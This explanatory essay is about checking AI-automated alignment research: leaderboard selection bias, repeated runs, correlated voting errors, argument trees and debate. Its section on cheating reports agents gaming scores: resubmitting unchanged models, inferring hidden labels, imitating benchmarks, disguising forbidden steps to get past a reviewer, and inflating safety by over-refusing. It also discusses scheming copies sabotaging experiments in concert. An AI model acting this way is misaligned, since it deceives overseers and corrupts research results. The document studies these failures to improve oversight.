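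### Do the improvements extend beyond the scored tests?

The agents found methods that improved the scored benchmarks for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the safety gap. For deception, the figure was 82% in the main run and averaged 85% over several runs.

Chen and colleagues first checked whether these gains were real using held-out benchmarks, each meant to test the same underlying behaviour in a different setting. The held-out benchmark for deception, for example, gives the model other kinds of incentive to deceive. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains also persisted when Chen and colleagues applied a selected method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, although even the largest of these were small by current standards.

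The held-out benchmark is not a completely clean test of the selected methods, because Chen and colleagues used it to choose among the leading methods for each failure. They then used the chosen methods on larger models and in tests with Petri, an auditing tool. In a Petri audit, an AI auditor invents scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour and talks to the model for several turns, and an AI judge rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The Petri scores are better evidence because they were not used to choose methods in the main experiments. Models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

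The audits also suggest that, past some point, methods with higher benchmark scores stop producing safer models. The untrained deception model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, while the winning method reduced it to 5.7. A method near the bottom, with a barely positive benchmark score, got 8.1, which is worse than no training. Results for hidden instructions were similar, except that the winner did slightly better than the middle method. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures. They offer several explanations, including that the benchmarks stop tracking what Petri measures once a method does well enough. A lab should therefore audit a few methods from lower down the leaderboard along with the winner.

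### What the pass marks allow

Chen and colleagues' capability check can miss a moderate loss in any one model, so it is more revealing to look at all ten winning methods together. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because the ten cases share test questions and some share a model. Scores on college-level knowledge held steady or rose in eight cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven. The methods probably do reduce capability, mainly in following instructions.

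A model can look safer simply by refusing more often. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each of two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. On the 32-billion model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions had this fault. The highest-scoring of them reached 48 out of 100, while the best accepted submission reached 22.

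In both runs the winner only just passed the refusal check. Similarly, on five of the ten failures, the instruction-following loss was close to the most that the capability check allows. The scoring rewards extra safety but doesn't penalize damage below the limit, so agents will tend to use up whatever loss the rules allow. A lab that would mind losing 10 points could subtract the loss from the score.

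### An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8

In most of these experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Whether a model can help align its successor matters more for the future. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together and could change only the training data.

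It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

The result doesn't show that 60 hours of agent work can replace a production process. The agent was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65%, so the score is biased upward, as any score used for selection is. The score covers only ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement survives extensive later training on other tasks. The successor also wasn't much stronger, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that the approach works only on small open models.

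### How agents got scores they hadn't earned

Wen and colleagues found several kinds of gaming, and say that none of them had predicted any of it.

On mathematics and code, some agents exploited patterns in the data that correlated with the right label but had nothing to do with the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had already tried to remove such patterns, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty. Other agents found a legitimate way to work out the answers to a coding problem without using either model, which solved the task but didn't answer the research question. Agents also tried many random seeds, the arbitrary starting values that make one training run differ from another, and built on whichever gave the best result. Some worked out hidden labels from how the score changed between submissions.

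Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries, but preventing them was harder. Capping the number of submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and kept making entries of this kind.

Chen and colleagues' design removes one of these opportunities, because an agent that submits a trained model can't change the answer to one question and see how the score changes. Shortcuts are still possible, though. Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on their harder held-out problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. A hidden test is of little use against shortcuts if it comes from the same process as the visible one, which is a good reason to test on a dataset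 that someone else built in a different way.

Li and colleagues take a similar precaution with agents that write benchmarks. The agent tries to write questions that are hard for certain models, and it could succeed by exploiting those models' quirks. So the researchers also score other models, whose results never reach the agent, to see whether the questions are hard in general.

The 39 confirmed cases of cheating in Chen and colleagues' study, out of 1,601 methods, were of three main kinds:

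| Kind of cheating | Cases | Did it work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resubmitting an unchanged model and hoping for a luckier score | 26 | One reached the top three on its leaderboard |
| Building training data to imitate a benchmark | 10 | None reached the top three |
| Disguising a forbidden step to get it past the reviewer | 8 | None reached the top three |

The cases add up to more than 39 because some attempts fit more than one category. The count includes failed attempts, and no cheating attempt became a method that the study reports.

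Resubmission probably matters least, since the one resubmission that did well reran a method that already worked. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer are more worrying, even though they failed, because the agent was trying to defeat the check. Chen and colleagues found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show up in its reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models.

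### The best of 150

Scores can mislead even if every agent is honest. Each measured score is the method's true quality plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly selects for favorable noise.

Suppose a team tries 150 equally good methods, and the noise in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 150 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will look about 2 × 2.65 = 5.3 points better than it is. This happens without any cheating, and reviewing the winner's code or description would not reveal it.

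A noise level of 2 points is realistic. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks average around 200 questions. At an accuracy near 50%, a score on 200 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the average of three such scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The bias would be somewhat smaller in practice, because methods that answer the same questions share some of this noise, and the shared part doesn't favour any of them.

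Usually the methods aren't equally good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case, which, leaving out noise that all the methods share, comes to:

overstatement = k × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the methods' true quality, and k depends on the number of methods (2.65 for 150). If s is 0, the overstatement is the 5.3 points above. If s is also 2 points, the winner looks 7.5 points better than the average method, and half of that difference is real. If s is 10 points, the overstatement falls to about 1 point. Selection bias is therefore a bigger problem when a team chooses between methods of similar quality, as it often will near the top of a leaderboard.

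Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores are biased upwards because each is the highest of roughly 150. A bias of 5 points would make little difference to the finding that a method closes 82% of the deception gap. It would matter for sycophancy, where the best method closed about 26%, and for any claim that the winner is better than the runner-up.

The formula also helps explain why limits on submissions did so little in Wen and colleagues' study. With 10 equally good methods, k is about 1.54, so the winner still looks 3.1 points better than it is. Cutting the number of tries from 150 to 10 removes less than half of the bias. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that submits one unchanged model ten times and keeps the best score. The evaluator can remove the incentive to resubmit by recording the average score of repeated submissions.

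Larger tests help more. Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems where a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. When every round reused the same 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on fresh questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Their formula doesn't fully describe these systems because it assumes a fresh set of questions for each decision, whereas here an early lucky score also affects which later changes are accepted.

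The simplest remedy is to choose the winner and then score it again on questions that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang found that scoring both the starting and final instructions on 64 such questions removed the bias on average, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points. The running example would need more than 64, because at an accuracy near 50% it takes about 625 questions to bring the noise in one model's score down to 2 points. The lab should also set these questions aside before the search begins and use them only once. If it tries the runner-up whenever the winner scores poorly on them, it is using them for selection too.

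## Repeating the work with separate model instances

Even a score on fresh questions doesn't show whether the worker carried out the method correctly, or whether someone else following the write-up would get the same result. Finding out requires repeating the work. If a lab can afford to have a model run an experiment once, it can usually afford to have other instances repeat it.

### Re-running, rebuilding and changing the conditions

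The easiest way to repeat the work is to run the same code again. The training piece in the running example already requires code that rebuilds the weights with one command, so a script can do this without a model. If the lab changes the random seed each time, it also learns how much the result varies by chance. But a bug in the code will affect every run in the same way.

A fresh instance can instead rebuild the experiment from the one-page method and the input files, without seeing the original code, logs or scores. Suppose the original worker forgot to remove the honesty instruction from the training data. X may then learn to resist pressure only when that instruction is present, which makes M look useless on the hidden tests. Re-running the original code gives the same poor score. A fresh instance that writes its own code probably won't make the same mistake, and its better score will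 show that the two runs differ somewhere.

Re-running and rebuilding don't show whether M works elsewhere. To find out, the lab has to apply M to new data or another model. It could use history questions instead of science questions, kinds of pressure that the 35 templates leave out, or a larger model than Gemma-2-2B. Chen and colleagues did this kind of repetition when they tested larger models, as did Wen and colleagues when they moved from chat to code, where one of their two methods stopped working.

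| Problem with the original result | Re-run the code | Rebuild from the write-up | New data or models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker reported a lucky seed | Exposes it, with new seeds | Probably exposes it | Probably exposes it |
| The code contains a slip | Misses it | Usually exposes it | Misses it if the code is reused |
| The write-up omits a step that matters | Misses it | Usually exposes it | Misses it if the code is reused |
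| M works only on science questions | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |
| The tests measure the wrong kind of deception | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it unless the new tests measure the right kind |

A failed rebuild is hard to interpret because the instance doing the rebuilding may have made a mistake. Suppose instances reproduce 70% of sound results and seem to reproduce 10% of unsound ones. If half of all results are sound, a successful rebuild raises the probability that a result is sound to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.05), or about 88%. A failed rebuild lowers it only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%.

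A lab therefore needs to know how often its agents can rebuild experiments that do work. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring agents on research that people completed after the model's training cutoff, so that the model can't know the outcome. A lab could use these projects to replace the made-up 70% with a measured figure.

If two rebuilders fill a gap in the write-up differently, they have tested different methods, and their results may differ even if neither made a mistake. When Chen and colleagues gave agents ideas written by human researchers, for example, they told the agents to fill in whatever details the proposal left unspecified.

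### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose each model instance answers the same yes-or-no question, such as whether M closes at least a quarter of the deception gap, and is wrong 10% of the time. The lab takes the majority answer from three instances.

If the errors are independent, all three instances are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. There are three ways for exactly two to be wrong, with total probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time.

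Now suppose that half of the error rate comes from a cause that all three share, such as an ambiguous sentence that every instance misreads in the same way. With probability 5%, the cause is present and all three are wrong. In the other 95% of cases, each instance makes its own errors 5% of the time, so a majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The overall error rate is

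0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.057

or 5.7%. (Each instance is wrong 9.75% of the time under these assumptions. Adjusting the numbers to make it exactly 10% gives 5.8%.)

| Instances voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

Adding more instances can reduce only the errors that instances make independently. When the shared cause is present, a thousand instances do no better than three, so the error rate never falls below 5%.

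Shared causes are not always this severe. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models them more generally, with a shared failure that changes every worker's error rate without necessarily making them all wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that in such cases, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that a shared factor pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. If instances remain right more often than wrong, the shared factor only slows the improvement. A large enough vote can therefore overcome a confusing instruction that raises the error rate from 10% to 30%, but not one that most instances misread.

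Shared errors also make unanimous agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. With independent errors, a unanimous answer from three instances is wrong only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for a two-to-one majority. With half the errors shared, a unanimous answer is wrong 5.8% of the time and a majority answer from a split 5.0%. Unanimity is no reason for extra confidence in this example because the unanimous answers include every case in which the shared cause made all three instances wrong.

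Separate instances can also make the same error because they share a hidden aim. Instances of a scheming model can sabotage an experiment in the same way without communicating, because the same model with the same instructions may choose the same opportunity each time. Repetition restricts such a model somewhat, since copies that sabotage in different ways will produce different results. But agreement among copies of an untrusted model is very weak evidence that the model is honest.

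### How often errors coincide

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method is reliable only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more.

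Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, with the same individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 125 inputs.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so having different teachers was not enough to prevent shared failures.

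They concluded that N-version programming may still help, but less than it would if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated their experiment by having AI agents built on 23 models write the same missile program. Consistent with their conclusion, combining versions was more reliable, on average, than using a single one.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from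 different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. Newer models make fewer errors overall, but if the trend continues, a second model will be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

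It is useful to convert these overlaps into a number of independent votes. If n voters' errors have an average correlation r, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r at 0.39 for nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. Nine such judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answers here were the majority opinions of 100 people on sentences that people often disagree about, which may make the models look less reliable than they would on clearer questions. But Kohli found about two effective votes on a separate task, choosing the better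 of two answers, as well.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result in forecasting, where the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

The measurements closest to research checking come from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept a piece of work, including programs and mathematical solutions with planted errors. Repeated samples from one model were nearly identical, with a median correlation of 1.00. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. (Li and Hai estimate the correlation between underlying tendencies to err, which is usually higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers that Kohli measured.)

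Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate that remains when infinitely many equally accurate, equally correlated voters take a majority:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, ρ is the correlation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.6, the result is 4.9%. So the example in which half of a 10% error rate is shared is close to what the measurements suggest for models from different families. For copies of one model, a vote would remove much less of the error. The correlation varied widely between pairs of models and between tasks, though, and a long experiment gives copies more chances to diverge than a single verdict does.

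### A million steps without an error

The experiment in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all this. Its system, MAKER, used votes among copies of one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to complete more than a million consecutive steps correctly.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model instance worked on only one move. It received the overall strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system queried new instances until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

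If an instance is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

If a single instance handled each step, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would lead to about a thousand mistakes over the puzzle's million steps. Voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per step, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 1 in 1,000.

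This works only if different copies rarely make the same mistake on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step was wrong in both runs. They also discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because such answers tended to be wrong in similar ways. When they accepted these answers in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding the answers removed some of these cases, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

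The puzzle suits voting unusually well. Every step has one correct answer, and a program can tell whether two answers match exactly. The instances are given the strategy, so an error is usually a slip in following it rather than a misunderstanding. Because the steps are so similar and their answers so easy to compute, Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate before starting. Most importantly, the right answer must be more common than any particular wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most common on even one step, adding more votes makes voting more likely to select it.

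Parts of the running example are similar. Matching rows of data to their templates or copying scores from logs into a table can involve occasional slips. A vote would catch most of them, though a script would be better still. Judging whether the tests measure the deception that matters is very different, because the answers won't match word for word and all the copies may share the same misconception. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early trials on multiplying large numbers, but otherwise leave generating ideas and plans to future work.

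### Agents that settle on the same idea

Copies of a model also tend to choose the same approach. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families and measured how evenly the agents were spread across them. Nine agents without assigned directions quickly concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Another nine, each assigned a different broad direction to start from, explored a wider range of ideas, improved faster and reached a higher final score.

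Chen and colleagues saw even stronger convergence. Of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following an approach from earlier published work. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on two other failures, the agents changed their training method when another worked better.

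But in this study, giving five agents different human-written ideas to start from did not improve the results, and teams that explored more widely did not score higher. The results may differ from Wen and colleagues' because Wen and colleagues assigned vague directions, while Chen and colleagues assigned specific methods. The tasks were also different, so it's hard to know.

When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model considered novel, the agents found less typical ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The power-seeking result suggests that agents can miss better methods when they converge on the usual one, though novelty alone is not a reason to prefer a method.

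Convergence may do little harm when a lab only wants a method that works, but it is a bigger problem when the lab treats agreement as evidence. The agents working on sycophancy shared their reading and their results, so their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is the best one. Similarly, if a lab asks three instances to design their own tests of M, it will probably get three similar tests. The lab should assign each instance a different kind of test, such as one with factual questions, one with long conversations, and one with tasks in which lying would help the model reach a goal.

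### Choosing repetitions and handling disagreement

A different model is usually better for a rebuild than another copy of the original worker, but it isn't clear how much the model's family matters. Kim and colleagues found somewhat more overlap in errors between models from the same company. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai couldn't establish that models from the same family were more likely to accept the same bad work. A lab can measure the overlap directly by giving candidate models experiments with planted errors and choosing a pair that miss different ones. A model from another developer may also be less likely to share a particular hidden aim, but these studies didn't measure that, and it is a guess based on how developers train models.

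Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was correct on 98.4%. This is another reason to prefer subtasks with a real acceptance test, which can accept a correct answer even if only one model found it.

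Asking the same model to think differently seems less promising. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave copies of a model different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The aim was to make their errors differ, but this didn't solve the problem. A different method has to change where errors could come from, for instance by using data someone else collected or measuring deception in another way.

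In a majority vote of three, the lab needs to run the third instance only if the first two disagree. If each instance errs independently 10% of the time, this takes 2.18 runs on average instead of 3 and gives the same answer. If errors are as strongly correlated as Li and Hai found, going beyond three to five copies adds little, and the money would be better spent on a rebuild by another model or a test on new data.

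The number of instances that must agree should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. If wrongly accepting M is much worse than wrongly rejecting it, the lab should require more than a bare majority. Li and Hai found that choosing the threshold according to how bad each error is reduced the average loss by about 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for correlated errors reduced it by another 3 percentage points.

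When repetitions disagree, the lab should first check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Two equally good models, each scored on a separate set of 200 questions at an accuracy near 50%, will differ by more than 10 points about one time in twenty. If the gap is larger than that, the lab can locate the cause by training with one worker's data and the other's code, then doing the reverse. If the difference depends on which data was used, someone should compare the two data files. If the workers interpreted the instructions in different but reasonable ways, the lab needs to correct the instructions and repeat both runs.

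When the runs disagree, the lab should treat M as unproven until someone has explained the difference, rather than outvote the dissenting run or repeat the experiment until the results agree. Knight and Leveson describe a similarly cautious approach in railway signalling in Gothenburg, where two programs calculated the same quantity and the signals turned red if their results differed.

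## Checking an argument one step at a time

Some research output is an argument, so there is no score to recompute. In the running example, a worker has to judge whether the tests measure the deception that matters. Suppose it hands in eight pages arguing that they do. Other instances may well make much the same argument, so the lab can't rely on their agreement and needs a way to check the argument itself.

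### Laying an argument out as a tree

An argument is easier to check in parts if its author writes it as a tree. The conclusion, or root claim, goes at the top. Below it are subclaims that should together establish it, and below each subclaim is its evidence or a further layer of subclaims. The eight pages might reduce to this:

- Root claim: the hidden tests measure the deception that matters for releasing X.
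  - Subclaim 1: when X deceives users, it usually does so by giving in to pressure. Evidence: 200 logged conversations.
  - Subclaim 2: the tests provoke the same behaviour. Evidence: the test questions and X's answers.
  - Subclaim 3: models that score better on the tests deceive users less. Evidence: test scores and audit ratings for four models.

This tree has four steps to judge. In three of them, the judge checks whether some evidence supports a subclaim. In the fourth, the judge checks whether the root claim follows if all the subclaims are true. It might not, because X could only rarely deceive people without any pressure, but do so when the stakes are highest.

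Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes a similar layout that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team uses to plan research. It starts at the top with the claim that a model is safe to use on some range of problems, continues with the subclaims this claim depends on, and ends at the bottom with research problems concrete enough for many people to attempt in parallel.

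Different people can judge different steps, and someone judging subclaim 2 doesn't need to know what depends on it. But that person may have too little context to judge it well.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought tested this with people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with a tree of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Judges who never saw the review looked at one step at a time and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the material below it in the tree.

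Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 of them with true root claims, and collected 2,722 judgements. Each tree came in three versions: the claim alone, the claim with quotations (depth 1), and the claim with subclaims and quotations (depth 2). The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, and at least four people judged each step.

Two settings turned these estimates into a verdict. The percentile determined how much influence the most sceptical judges had. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step passed if the value at the chosen percentile exceeded the threshold, and a root claim passed only if every step did.

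Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. At depth 2, the results depended heavily on the settings:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted. Ought cared most about precision, since accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one. The settings in the top row come close to giving every judge a veto. Under those settings, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

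The 0.91 precision is weak evidence. It rests on only 11 accepted claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to nearly 1. Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the result look better than it would on new trees. Depth 1, with its own best settings, reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, and Ought couldn't show that the extra layer made a real difference.

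Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. In eight of them, the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None showed that the reviewer wanted the politics to spread, and in fact the reviewer wanted the film's artistic treatment of history to spread. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

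In other cases, the meaning was spread over the whole review. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Readers of the full review could tell that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear. Some true claims failed for the same reason. A reviewer can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 true claims that failed, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8.

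Ought's staff wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees, so the results might have been worse for harder claims. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree. Ought hoped to show that deeper trees work better and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. But in a later comment on Owain_Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a reader, Wei Dai, called the results inconclusive and said he could find nothing more recent.

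### Why long sound arguments fail

Low recall is partly a consequence of the weakest-link rule. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, all sound, and the judges wrongly reject a sound step 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the argument survives with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so the lab would throw away 64% of its sound 20-step arguments.

| Sound steps | Survive if judges wrongly reject 5% | Survive if judges wrongly reject 1% |
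| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

To keep 90% of sound 20-step arguments, the judges could wrongly reject only about one step in 200. Ought's judges were far from this. A recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps corresponds to rejecting about 19% of the steps in true trees, and at that rate fewer than 2% of 20-step arguments would survive. (Some of those steps deserved rejection, because the experts had built them badly.)

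Splitting an argument into more steps does not necessarily make the conclusions that pass more reliable. Suppose that each unsound argument has one bad step among its 20, and that judges accept a sound step 95% of the time and catch a bad step 80% of the time. An unsound argument then passes with probability 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 7.5%. If half of all arguments are sound, 83% of those that pass are sound. The figure is the same with 5 steps, because judges' mistaken rejections of the extra sound steps lower the pass rates of sound and unsound arguments by the same proportion. The 80% is optimistic for a saboteur's argument, since a saboteur would put the flaw where judges are least likely to notice it.

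The lab could ask for a second opinion and reject a step only if both judges reject it. If the judges' errors were independent, 95% of sound 20-step arguments would pass, but the chance of catching a bad step would fall from 80% to 64%. A second opinion also doesn't help when both judges lack the same context, as Ought's judges often did. Sending the rejected step back to its author for more detail is probably better.

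### Models that answer and check in steps

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tried splitting up a language model's reasoning. They wanted to know whether the reasoning the model writes down is faithful, meaning that it actually leads to the model's answer. If it is unfaithful, someone who checks it is not checking how the model reached its answer.

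One experiment compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with a method in which the model lists subquestions, answers each in a separate context, and combines the answers. It used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
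| Answer's sensitivity to mistakes inserted in the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a misleading cue | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

If someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Answers changed much more readily when the reasoning was split into subquestions, which suggests that the model was using them. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts protected the model from misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, presumably because an instance that sees only a subquestion usually doesn't see the cue. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points.

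That drawback was found in a 2023 model, and checking an argument is a different task from answering a question. In Sun (2026), *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a much stronger model was more accurate when it worked in steps. Sun tested it on 21 research-level proofs written by AI, 11 of them valid. The model classified 15.3 correctly on average when it was given the whole text at once, and 18 when it went through the proof one sentence at a time.

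Sun also built a stricter checker. For every step, it writes out a fuller derivation and separates what comes from the proof, what comes from the literature, and what is trivial. An outside theorem needs a proof or a precise citation, along with a note on why it applies. The checker rechecks any step that seems flawed, splits steps that are too coarse, and accepts the proof only if every step passes. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs, including one that the simpler methods had accepted every time, but it also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones.

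These wrongful rejections resemble Ought's. One proof concerned a kind of group that specialists assume to be "linear" without saying so. Without that convention, the checker didn't supply the assumption and rejected the proof. It accepted the proof when Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. An isolated judge in alignment research could similarly reject a sound step that relies on an unstated assumption everyone in the field takes for granted.

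The comparison includes too few proofs to establish that splitting is the best approach. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws, though Sun suspects that its training data included published discussions of the problems. Larger tests also show that checking steps is still hard for models. *LeanPRM* (2026) asked four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to label every step in a set of proofs as correct or incorrect. They got all the labels right for 72% to 80% of the proofs.

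### Debate: judging only the disputed step

A judge who checks every step of a sound 20-step argument has 20 chances to reject it by mistake. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a human judge has to rule on only one step.

One model defends a claim by breaking it into subclaims. An opposing model picks the subclaim it thinks is false, and the defender breaks that one down too. This continues until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to settle. In the running example, the opponent might dispute subclaim 3, then the audit rating of one of the four models, and then the auditor's reading of one conversation. The judge reads that conversation and decides who is right. If every claim rests on ten others and the tree has four layers below the root, the judge looks at only one of the 10,000 pieces of evidence at the bottom.

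The risk of wrongly rejecting a sound 20-step argument might then be 5% instead of 64%. It would be higher if the opponent could predict which sound step the judge will misunderstand. The opponent also has to try to win, but if both debaters are copies of a scheming model, the opponent may deliberately attack the wrong step.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of questions a judge has to settle grows only logarithmically. But the theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, and it is still unknown whether debates between real models behave this way.

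### Flaws that neither side can find

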